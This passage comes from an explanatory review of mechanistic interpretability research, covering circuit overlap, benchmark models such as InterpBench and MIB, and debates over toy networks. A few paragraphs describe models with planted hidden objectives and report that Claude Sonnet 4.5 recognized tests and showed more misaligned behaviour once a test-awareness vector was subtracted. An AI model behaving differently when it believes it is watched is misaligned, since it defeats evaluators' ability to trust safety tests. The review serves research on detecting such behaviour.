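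When the components were single MLP neurons, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. But only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred across the task's examples. Whole MLPs were too coarse to distinguish the tasks, and the important neurons varied too much between examples to describe a task in general.

Arithmetic and language seem to be more clearly separate. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared circuits in five models, using a stricter cutoff of 2.5%. Circuits for arithmetic overlapped little with circuits for linguistic tasks, while circuits for similar tasks overlapped more. Neither arithmetic nor linguistic circuits could do the other's tasks well on their own.

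The two studies are compatible. Removing an MLP that every task depends on will hurt performance on all of them, but that MLP can't complete any task alone. A stricter cutoff may also exclude some of these general-purpose parts.

### Teaching one small network several rules

Researchers can add tasks to a small network and see whether the tasks help or hinder each other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences of numbers modulo 127 in which each number depends on the previous two. Under one rule, each number is the sum of the previous two, so 1, 2 continues with 3, 5, 8. Under another, it is twice the last number plus three times the one before, so 1, 2 continues with 7, 20, 61. If the first sequence stops after three numbers, the task is ordinary modular addition.

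When a tag identified the rule at each step, a two-layer network learned ten rules and a four-layer network learned 20. When the network had to infer the rule from the sequence, the same two-layer network learned only two. Even much larger networks learned no more than about four when trained on all the rules at once. Adding the rules one at a time raised the limit to five rules with two layers and ten rules with four layers. In one such run, adding the second rule initially reduced accuracy on the first, but that accuracy recovered as training on both continued.

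The amount of data determined whether two rules helped or hindered each other. The network generalized on the second rule when trained on 30% of that rule's examples alone, but not when 5% of the first rule's examples were added. It failed to generalize on the first rule from 30% of that rule's examples alone, but succeeded once it also saw half of the second rule's examples. Most of these combinations were run with a single random seed, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. The researchers repeated one series with four seeds and again found that a little data from another rule can hurt while a lot can help.

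Positive transfer suggests that the rules share something, perhaps the representation of numbers modulo 127. The researchers also found that in two-layer networks, a linear probe on the second layer's MLP identified the rule in force with about 98% to 99% accuracy, while a probe on the first layer did no better than chance. These probe results fit two explanations equally well: the network may have one shared circuit and a signal that sets the rule, or separate neurons for each rule and a signal that switches between them. Ablating the neurons used for one rule and then testing the network on the other would help distinguish these explanations.

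### How to test for overlap

These checks apply both to new experiments and to published claims that two behaviours do or don't share a circuit.

1. Choose the comparison tasks before finding any circuits. Include a similar task, an unrelated one, and one that shares only the form of the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of heads between symbolic and natural-language prompts, but cautions that both end in yes or no, so the shared heads may only be handling the answer.
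2. Use the same method and kind of component for every task, and circuits of equal size. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). One of those methods, applied to two different tasks, gave an average overlap of 0.56.
3. Calculate the overlap expected by chance. Random sets of n and m components out of N share nm/N on average. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, and Merullo and colleagues' circuits had 29 and 28, so chance predicts about two shared heads instead of 25.
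4. Allow for parts that every circuit tends to include, and vary the cutoff. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, of which 26 are MLPs. If a 10% cutoff selected 23 MLPs for each of two tasks, the circuits would have to share at least 20 of them, whatever the tasks were.
5. Measure the overlap between versions of the same task. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of one task had an average overlap of between 0.30 and 0.66 in their most important connections. An overlap of 0.4 between two different tasks may therefore be as high as one could expect.
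6. Ablate the shared components, the components unique to each task, and a random set of the same size and type. Measure every task each time. If the shared components matter and the unique ones do no more damage than the random set, the behaviour has no circuit of its own at that level of detail.
7. Run each task with only the other's circuit, in both directions. For two variants of a task in Qwen2.5-7B, the first variant's circuit recovered 39% of the model's performance on the second, whose own circuit recovered 93%. In the other direction, the figures were 96% and 108%. The overlap was 0.46 either way, so it could not reveal this asymmetry.
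8. If the overlap is low, check whether different parts do the same job, as the copying heads in GPT-2 XL do, or whether a rotation fitted on some examples aligns the two representations on others.

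## Choosing a test model between toy and frontier

The modular addition network does only one thing, so researchers can't use it to practise looking for overlap between circuits. It also lacks the self-repair and unfamiliar text that make language models harder to analyse. To test a method against these difficulties, researchers need a different model, where they usually know less about the right answer and each experiment takes more compute.

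| Test model | What the researcher knows | Training data | Cost | Difficulties it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer compiled from a program | The whole algorithm | None | Very low | Almost none |
| Transformer trained to contain a chosen circuit | Which components do what | Random inputs to one small task | Low | Natural-looking weights |
| Board-game model | The rules and the state of the board | Records of games | Low to moderate | Many features at once |
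| Small story model | How simple the text is | Simple short stories | Moderate | Many behaviours in one model |
| GPT-2 small and similar | Circuits that other researchers have proposed | Web text | Moderate | Self-repair and shared components |
| Open model with billions of parameters | Usually only the right answers | Very large text collections | High | All of the above, plus long written reasoning |

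Weight-sparse transformers and models with planted hidden goals are hard to place in this order. Sparse models learn from real data but have unusual weights. The designers of a hidden goal know the behaviour they planted but not the mechanism that produces it.

### What each kind of model offers

In 2023, David Lindner and others released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The first MLP marks every "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks by attending equally to all positions so far. For the input "a x x b", the output is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The researcher knows what every component does, but most of the weights and activations are zero and there is no superposition. Compiled models are therefore useful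 for finding bugs in an interpretability tool, but they don't show well how it will perform on trained networks.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used compiled programs as blueprints for more realistic networks. They assigned each part of a program to a head or MLP in an ordinary transformer, then trained the transformer to meet three requirements:

1. It gives the right answers.
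2. If a component in the circuit takes its activation from a second input, the output changes exactly as it would in the compiled program after the same swap.
3. If a component outside the circuit takes its activation from a second input, the output doesn't change.

The third requirement was new. Without it, components outside the intended circuit still affected the answer. The collection has 86 models, most of which took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. The weights of the plotted example look much like those of a normally trained network. The planting isn't perfect, since setting components outside the circuit to zero can still change the output, although replacing them with their averages does not.

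ACDC removes a network's connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, while subnetwork probing learns which components to keep. In earlier comparisons, the two methods had performed about equally well on circuits found by people, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 of the circuits planted in InterpBench's models. These models are still very small, however, and each does one task with too few features to show superposition.

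A researcher who trains a transformer on a board game doesn't know which algorithm it will learn, but can use the rules to work out the position of every piece after every move. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and others used these known positions to test sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello models, checking whether features matched facts such as a knight standing on a particular square. The autoencoders recovered much of the board but did less well than linear probes, which are trained on labelled positions. A low score doesn't always mean the method failed, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong features, as happened when probes were used to find black and white pieces in Othello.

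Story models are closer to ordinary language models. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li reported in 2023 that models with fewer than ten million parameters could write fluent stories when trained on text a small child would understand. Such a model has to handle grammar, characters and events together, yet it is small enough to retrain many times. Training on simple text isn't enough to make the model interpretable, since nearly all the nonzero weights of an ordinary story model failed the earlier test of individual weights.

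GPT-2 small has the best-studied circuits of any pretrained language model, but it can do few of the tasks researchers now care about. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) found that the model completed 92% of the John and Mary sentences correctly but scored 9% or less on arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science.

Open models with billions of parameters can do these tasks, but preparing the tests takes more work. Many methods for finding circuits need pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one relevant respect. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuit discovery has mostly been limited to a few standard tasks because such pairs are hard to construct from ordinary datasets.

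### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on several of these models. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small transformer with a planted circuit for the John and Mary task. The tasks are that one, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. One of its two tracks tests how well methods find circuits. The other tests how well they find a particular variable in the activations, and it also uses questions about cities.

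To score a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt. Suppose the full model puts the right answer 4 points ahead of the contrasting prompt's answer, and replacing everything puts it 4 points behind. If a circuit with 1% of the connections puts it 2 points ahead, its faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. They repeat this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher when the circuits include components that help the model. They also calculate the area between the curve and 1, which measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, so lower is better.

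This distance barely reflects how well very small circuits work. Circuit size is measured on a linear scale from 0 to 1, so circuits with up to 10% of the connections cover only a tenth of the scale. A method that recovers nothing until it has half of the connections, and everything once it has all of them, scores 0.75, the same as random circuits on GPT-2's names task. Two methods that differ only in whether their 1% circuits work would differ by about 0.01.

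A version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) performed best on average in the circuit track. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each connection took its value from the contrasting prompt. EAP-IG makes this estimate more accurate by taking gradients at several points between the two prompts.

In the variable track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for the part of the activations that holds one of its variables, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a method has found the carry, replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations where such swaps have the predicted effect, did best. This is unsurprising, because it was the only method that used the proposed algorithm to learn its features.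 More interestingly, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the individual numbers in the activation vector when researchers used the algorithm to choose from each.

No method found the carry convincingly. On Llama-3.1 8B, distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 52% of cases on average across layers and 66% at the best layer. The Gemma results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form the methods can't find.

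*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. One team entered two methods in the variable track and raised the average success rate for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%, but made no progress on the carry (53%, against 54% for the existing method). Arad and colleagues warn that methods flexible enough to use curved features may find variables that the model doesn't contain.

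BlackboxNLP, the workshop that hosted the competition, organized a reproducibility challenge in 2026. Participants recheck published results with stronger baselines, ablations and new settings, and may submit negative findings. The closest thing to a successor to InterpBench is a set of 84 planted circuits with a written description of each component. It tests whether AI agents can explain a circuit once someone has located it.

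### Whether success carries over

Different models can solve the same task in very different ways. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained a one-layer model with two attention heads and no MLPs that solves a symbolic version of the John and Mary task perfectly. The circuit proposed for GPT-2 small has 26 heads, so a method that works on the small model has been tested on only a fraction of the difficulty.

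MIB's results show how much the ranking of methods can change. The planted-circuit score is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better and guessing gives about 0.5. The other two columns measure distance from the model's behaviour, so lower is better.

| Method | Planted circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
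| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP with contrasting prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching did worse than random on the planted circuit, best on GPT-2, and poorly on Qwen. EAP with average activations did well on the planted circuit and badly on GPT-2. EAP-IG between activations did well on all three. The comparison has limits, as there is only one planted model, the scores measure different things, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. But the results undermine Gupta and colleagues' claim that a method that fails on InterpBench's circuits will also fail on the most advanced language models. At least by the scores in use, a method can fail on a planted circuit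 and do well on a pretrained model.

The competition produced a similar case with two pretrained models. One entry, which scores whole paths through the network, had a distance of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen, not far from random. A method can therefore look excellent simply because its designers tested it on GPT-2.

Faithfulness scores may also be less reliable on pretrained models. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four circuit-finding methods on ten InterpBench models, which have planted circuits, and on four tasks in pretrained models. They then compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the full model's answer on new prompts less often than the other circuit in 8.7% of pairs from InterpBench models and 18.0% of pairs from pretrained ones. For EAP-IG,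 one of the four methods, the figures were 2.5% and 24.4%.

Some of that gap comes from ties, which can't count as wrong choices. Many pairs tied on the planted models because EAP-IG's circuits there agreed with the full model at least 99.7% of the time on average. For a method that learns which connections to keep, the gap was reversed, with 16.2% wrong choices on planted circuits and 13.2% on natural ones. A better score is still evidence of a better circuit, but success on planted circuits gives little idea of how often the score will be misleading on natural ones.

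Geng and colleagues traced many of the wrong choices to the test itself. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score highly because it happens to work well with the replacements. When they restored some of the original signals, the better circuit became the higher-scoring one in 96 of 100 selected cases.

They also measured how often the reference circuits match the full model's answers. The planted circuits matched 97% to 100% of the time. The published circuit for the names task matched 99% of the time, but the one for completing Python documentation matched only 34%. Published circuits are therefore a weaker standard than planted ones, and a new method that disagrees with a published circuit may be right.

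The results for agents are more encouraging. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents the location of each planted circuit and asked for an explanation. The best agent chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of components, and the best at describing the overall task got 83% right. On a natural circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, one agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 components. That is a similar success rate on a much larger model, but it comes from a single circuit, and the agent might have learned the explanation from earlier published work. Khan and colleagues left the names task out of their main test because agents might have already learned its explanation too.

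### What a benchmark score cannot settle

Researchers who build AI systems can try many ideas quickly because a test with undisputed answers weeds out the bad ones. Some people in interpretability argue that their field has no such test and can't easily create one. Nobody can be sure which algorithm a normally trained network learned, and a network forced to learn a chosen algorithm may not resemble a normal one. Pretrained models have the first problem and planted circuits have the second, so a higher score on either doesn't remove the need to test each claim carefully.

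A standard set of tools can also produce convincing mistakes. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor whose workings engineers fully understand. The methods found plenty of structure but missed how the chip processes information. Combining several scores doesn't fully prevent such mistakes. Geng and colleagues found that three common scores all favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits for the pretrained models, or about 8%.

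This is a reason to interpret benchmarks cautiously, but people who raise it often support building more models with known answers. Without planted circuits, nobody would have noticed that exact patching can rank the wrong connections first. It would be a mistake to tune a method until its score rises and then treat the score as evidence that its explanations are true.

### A worked choice

Once a new method for finding a circuit and describing what each part does has worked on modular addition, the next test should be InterpBench, whose models contain planted circuits. Compiled models are too easy, and failure on a large language model would be hard to interpret. If the method found no carry mechanism in Llama-3.1 8B, the reader wouldn't know whether the method had missed it or the model had none. On InterpBench, the reader would know the method had missed a circuit that was there.

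The reader should fix the method's settings on a few of the InterpBench models, then run it on the rest without looking at the answers. Three results would count as failure:

1. The method ranks the planted connections no better than EAP-IG, which is cheap and has done well on both planted and natural circuits. A method that costs more has to find something more.
2. It produces an equally convincing circuit for a transformer of the same shape with random weights. There is no learned algorithm to find there, so the method would be inventing explanations.
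3. It works only on tasks with a repeating pattern, like modular addition. Most InterpBench tasks instead involve things like counting, sorting and matching.

Before accepting the first or third result, the reader should repeat the test with more examples, since exact patching may have failed because it had too few. If the failure persists, it should count heavily, because these networks are small, do one task each and have a circuit that someone built in. A good faithfulness score on GPT-2 wouldn't outweigh it, since it only measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers.

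If the method passes, the next model should be GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences. It adds self-repair and shared components, and other researchers' circuits are still available for comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists four tests for a claimed circuit, and the reader can decide in advance what would count as failing each one.

| Test | Procedure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit | It does no more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type |
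| Sufficiency | Replace everything outside the circuit | It preserves no more of the behaviour than a random set of the same size |
| Interchange | Swap the circuit's activations between prompts with different answers | The model's answer doesn't follow the swap |
| Specificity | Ablate the circuit and run other tasks | They suffer as much as the names task |

If a circuit fails only the necessity test, the reader should also ablate the backup heads before rejecting it, because those heads can hide the damage. The sufficiency test needs more than one kind of replacement, because replacements can easily favour the wrong circuit. All four tests should use sentences that weren't used to find the circuit.

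A method that passes on GPT-2 should be tested on Qwen-2.5 0.5B with the same sentences before any larger model. This takes little extra work because the prompts already exist, and exact patching and the path-scoring method both failed on Qwen after doing well on GPT-2.

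## Decide what toy research is worth: the streetlight critique and its replies

Working up from planted circuits to Qwen takes time, and some researchers doubt that anyone should start with toy networks. Their complaint resembles the old joke about a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them somewhere else. Toy networks are the well-lit spot, because researchers know the rule, can test every input and can retrain the network as often as they like. The keys are whatever would reveal a dangerous behaviour in a large AI system.

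*The Field of AI Alignment* extends the streetlight critique beyond toy networks, arguing that most AI safety researchers tackle easy problems instead of the plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. But researchers can also use easy problems to test methods before trying them on harder ones, so the value of toy research depends partly on which of its methods and findings have proved useful elsewhere.

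### Casper's objections

Stephen Casper, who set the two blind challenges, gave the most detailed version of the complaint in a series of posts in 2023. He had four objections to how AI safety researchers did mechanistic interpretability.

Casper thought researchers cherry-picked their examples. Feature visualization, for instance, generates the image that most strongly activates a neuron in an image classifier. The pictures at the front of a well-known paper show recognizable things, but Casper found that visualizations from a deep layer of another network usually look much murkier. A network also contains an enormous number of possible circuits, so someone who inspects enough of them will find a few that look like neat mechanisms. Toy tasks raise the same problem. The papers he criticized didn't explain why their tasks were chosen, so readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had tried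 other tasks and given up on them.

He also thought that toy tasks make the answer easy to guess. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to write a program for, whereas modular addition is easy to program. He therefore expected the failures of advanced systems to come from mechanisms that are much harder to guess.

He also objected that experts had produced the explanations by hand, which doesn't scale, and that after years of work the field had not given engineers tools they would choose over the alternatives. He made these objections even to work he admired. He thought Nanda and colleagues had left little room for doubt about how their network worked, but that they and others should have gone on to practical problems such as debugging.

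In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), Casper argues that the hard step in reverse-engineering a network is guessing what program it runs. He considers testing the guess manageable, with methods such as causal scrubbing. Guessing is hard because it amounts to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description or from examples of what it should do. The number of candidate programs grows very quickly with length. If each step is one of ten operations, there are 100,000 programs with five steps and 10²⁰ with twenty.

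Reading the program off the network's structure is a kind of translation, which is also hard. In 2023, software could only partly automate translating Python into Java, even though both languages consist of discrete, readable symbols, unlike a network's weights. Casper compares explaining toy networks by hand to writing simple search algorithms by hand and calling it progress in program synthesis. In both cases, a person does the step that nobody knows how to automate.

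### How the objections hold up

The charge of cherry-picking applies more to the choice of tasks than to the results. Nanda and colleagues tested their account on every input and trained four more networks, so they did not select their evidence within the task. But researchers do prefer tasks that they expect to turn out neatly. The three circuits that OpenAI's team fully described in its sparse models looked simple, and Anthropic used informal notes to report that it had failed to explain small digit classifiers. Counting published successes therefore overestimates how often small networks can be explained. Benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks have since reduced the problem for methods that locate circuits.

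Toy tasks give away only part of the answer, because researchers know the rule but not the algorithm the network learned. A person would program addition modulo 113 by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if necessary. The network Nanda studied used cosines instead, an algorithm he called "unexpectedly beautiful" on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Knowing the rule still helped him, and the blind tests suggest that this advantage can be large. Knowing the rule can also mislead researchers, as it did with an elegant account of group multiplication that needed two revisions.

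On usefulness, Casper had a strong case in 2023, and the record since then is mixed. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that the number of success stories was rising fast. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours some examples:

- In the blind audit of the model with a hidden objective, a team with sparse autoencoders won so quickly that its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.
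- Google DeepMind researchers extracted a strategic concept from AlphaZero, a chess program, and taught it to grandmasters, who said that they had learned something from it.
- Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, could detect that a user's request was harmful even when a trick in the prompt had stopped the model from refusing it.

None of these came from reverse-engineering an algorithm in a toy network. Sparse autoencoders have the strongest link to toy research, since the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied gave researchers a reason to look for more features than neurons. Casper disputes even that link. He points out that Arora and others had described word vectors as superpositions of several meanings in 2016, and that machine-learning researchers had long studied much the same problem under the name "entanglement".

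### Using AI agents to generate hypotheses

Progress in AI has changed the objection about labour more than the others. Nanda needed about three weeks to analyse a network with 226,000 weights. If the work grew in proportion to the number of weights, GPT-3 would take one person about 45,000 years. A reader who replied to Casper suggested a more sensible target, where human labour grows more slowly than any power of the network's size. If it grew with the logarithm of the size, GPT-3 would take only about twice as long as the toy network. Casper concluded that automated hypothesis generation was the only kind of mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritize at that point.

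Researchers have since automated much of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the standard procedure. One language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The resulting label describes when a feature is active, which is much less than a program would provide.

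Language models have recently gone further. In the tests on planted circuits and on single weights, they produced hypotheses about mechanisms without an expert's help, but someone had already located the circuit or reduced the question to one weight. No agent has yet taken an ordinary large model and produced a verified algorithm for a behaviour whose rule nobody knew.

Automation also moves some of the labour from guessing to checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that one explainer can repeat the same mistake across every feature it describes, and that language models may report positive results selectively. One of its safeguards is to have human experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. For a dictionary of 10 million features, that is 500,000 reviews, or about 40 years of full-time work at ten minutes each. About 1,000 reviews would be enough to estimate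 the overall error rate to within three percentage points. But that rate wouldn't show which explanations are wrong, and a safety problem may depend on a single feature.

Models can't be relied on to explain themselves either, as Claude's account of how it does addition showed, and *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) concludes that researchers need deeper mechanistic checks. Casper's objections don't apply to using toy networks to test automated explainers. An explainer's error rate can be measured directly only where someone already knows the right explanation, as with planted circuits.

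### The defence of toy networks

Defenders can accept most of Casper's facts and still think toy networks worth studying, because a toy network isolates one difficulty at a time. When a method fails on a language model, the cause might be superposition, self-repair, an unusual prompt or a bad hypothesis. In the network that squeezed 100 known features into 50 neurons, researchers could study superposition without the other causes interfering. Small networks also take so little compute that researchers can train 100 of them to check an explanation, which nobody can do with a frontier model. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same group and found that about half of them departed from the best available account.

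Neuroscientists are having a similar argument. *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter, defends models with only a few neurons, a tradition that goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how one to three hidden neurons could carry out logical functions. The essay argues that researchers should develop tools on models whose workings they know, because otherwise they can't tell whether a tool gives real insight.

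The essay's best example concerns lesions, the neuroscientist's equivalent of ablations. Researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how the network works. They proposed silencing different combinations instead, and later applied this method to a model with 56 billion parameters. Circuit researchers can draw much the same lesson from GPT-2's backup heads, so the problem found in this very small network also matters in large ones.

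The essay's writer also finds it hard to imagine why a method that fails on a toy model would work at scale. That doubt is usually sensible, but exact patching failed on a planted circuit and did well on GPT-2.

The writer concedes that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects in deep visual networks. The two fields also use toy models differently. A neuroscientist's toy model represents something in a brain, and Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024) note in *Milking a spherical cow* that neuroscience has tended to emphasize data-grounded models that make specific, testable predictions. A network trained on modular addition doesn't represent any part of a language model until somebody derives a prediction from it, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did when they looked for circles in GPT-J.

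*The Pea the Mouse and the LLM* compares modular arithmetic and small transformers to Mendel's peas and to laboratory mice. Peas revealed a regularity in inheritance because their traits are easy to isolate and count. Mice allow controlled experiments, although many treatments that work in mice fail in people. The comparison is fair, and it also shows that toy findings need to be tested in larger models. Biologists know which mouse results fail in people because they run the human trials. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is the work on induction heads, which researchers went on to look for in dozens of larger models.

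When a reader of Casper's post made the same general point about science, Casper replied that he had "no qualms" with it. But he thought toy problems in interpretability were fundamentally easier than real ones, because a person can guess the program. He also expected toy work to lead eventually to competitive engineering, but saw no clear trend towards it in six years of circuits research.

ARC gives a different reply, that even small models are less well understood than people assume. It thinks researchers who want full understanding have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC regards fully understanding AlgZoo's tiny networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. The problem is not easy, since ARC has so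 far failed to fully understand a network with 432 parameters. But its argument doesn't apply to someone who would be satisfied with a partial understanding of the language model.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda's position has changed a lot. The modular addition result made him think researchers might eventually understand everything important in a neural network. Even so, he warned early on against building elegant theories on toy models without checking them in real ones. He had met people who wrote detailed research proposals about toy models without planning that check, and he called this a crucial mistake.

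By the time of his interview with 80,000 Hours, he no longer expected full understanding. He said that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well", though he thought it had been worth trying. He had once given the field a low chance of enormous success, and now gave it a high chance of moderate success.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their goal. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

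Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero on Anthropic's existing tests, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They understood very little of what else was happening in the model. Nanda's team acknowledges that such a vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, and so cause some of the misbehaviour it seems to reveal, but they doubt that it did here.

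The team's experience with sparse autoencoders pushed it in the same direction. During 2024 it worked on reducing their reconstruction error without knowing how much a given reduction mattered. It learned more by testing predictions on tasks. One prediction was that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, and this mostly proved false.

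In the post, Nanda's team leaves toy models and GPT-2 small off its list of good places to start an exploratory project, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that will not generalize. The team accepts that such projects can be excellent, but holds them to a higher standard and expects a convincing goal and a task that tests progress towards it. Testing a method on planted circuits, with the criteria for failure fixed beforehand, could meet that standard, but an open-ended investigation of another modular addition network probably would not.

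The team also has the impression that language models contain some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. If so, toy networks may be a reasonable guide to the legible structure but almost no guide to the heuristics. Addition in language models seems to fit this description.

One critic commented below the post that choosing projects this way steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. The team had partly conceded the point. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, and they want some of the field to continue with it. They argue only that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something else. They answered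 the question of whether they were giving up with "Maybe?" and added that in a strict sense they were.

### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author had gone further seven months earlier in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). They doubt that a bottom-up account of a large model is possible at all, and compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following individual molecules. They argue that nobody could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, because a model that could be compressed that far would not have needed to be so big. Compression also discards unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

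The critics also list disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drive a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different set of sentences.

Their argument about length counts against any explanation that one person must hold in mind. It doesn't apply to ARC's version of the goal, which allows an explanation to be as long as the optimization that produced the network and doesn't require anyone to read it. ARC says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". The point about unusual cases is stronger, and the simplified bracket-matching network's errors on unfamiliar patterns support it. The failed methods are weaker evidence because they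 mostly show that researchers accepted explanations after too few tests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is similar and supports their preference. But representation engineering is not reliably better, since steering models towards honesty made AuditBench's agent less successful.

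Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the pessimists in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He cites his team's work on weight-sparse models as evidence of progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. He also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell which explanation is right when several fit. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people in Gao's camp think that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures, and propose to start with loose tests of an explanation and tighten them as methods improve.

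A reader answered Gao that full human understanding of an AI system looks unattainable, because the world is very detailed and AI systems inherit much of that detail. The reader also asked what exactly the ambitious goal is. This matters because being able to answer any particular question about a model, given enough time, requires knowing far less at once than understanding all of it. According to *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), both camps have identified something important and both miss something. It agrees with the pragmatists that research needs grounding in actual behaviour.

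### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of this dispute concerns facts that researchers could check.

| Question | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Can anyone fully explain networks beyond a few dozen parameters? | A mechanistic estimate for ARC's 432-parameter network that is as efficient as sampling |
| Can AI agents supply the hypotheses? | Blind tests in which agents must both find and explain planted circuits |
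| Does a method's success on toy networks predict success on language models? | Rankings of many methods on many planted circuits and many pretrained models |
| Do toy results lead to useful tools? | A tool derived from toy work that beats prompting and probes on a task fixed in advance |

So far, the evidence on the first question has favoured the doubters. On the second, it has weakened the case for Casper's pessimism about scaling but has not refuted it.

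Even complete answers would not settle what to work on, because the choice also depends on how much a result is worth and whether it comes in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full reverse-engineering has a 5% chance of a result worth 100, and pragmatic work has a 60% chance of a result worth 10. Their expected values are nearly equal, at 5 and 6. If there is an even chance that the critical decisions about AI come before full reverse-engineering could succeed, its expected value falls to 2.5. But someone who thinks ruling out deception would be worth 300 would still put its expected value at 7.5, more than the 6 for pragmatic work, and should continue with reverse-engineering.

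Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years. Nanda also no longer believes that interpretability, or anything else, can guarantee that a neural network is not deceptive, so he sees no result worth 300 to aim for. Casper told AXRP in 2023 that if powerful systems might arrive soon, many people should work on engineering applications. He wanted a mixture of basic science and engineering, and objected only to the proportions.
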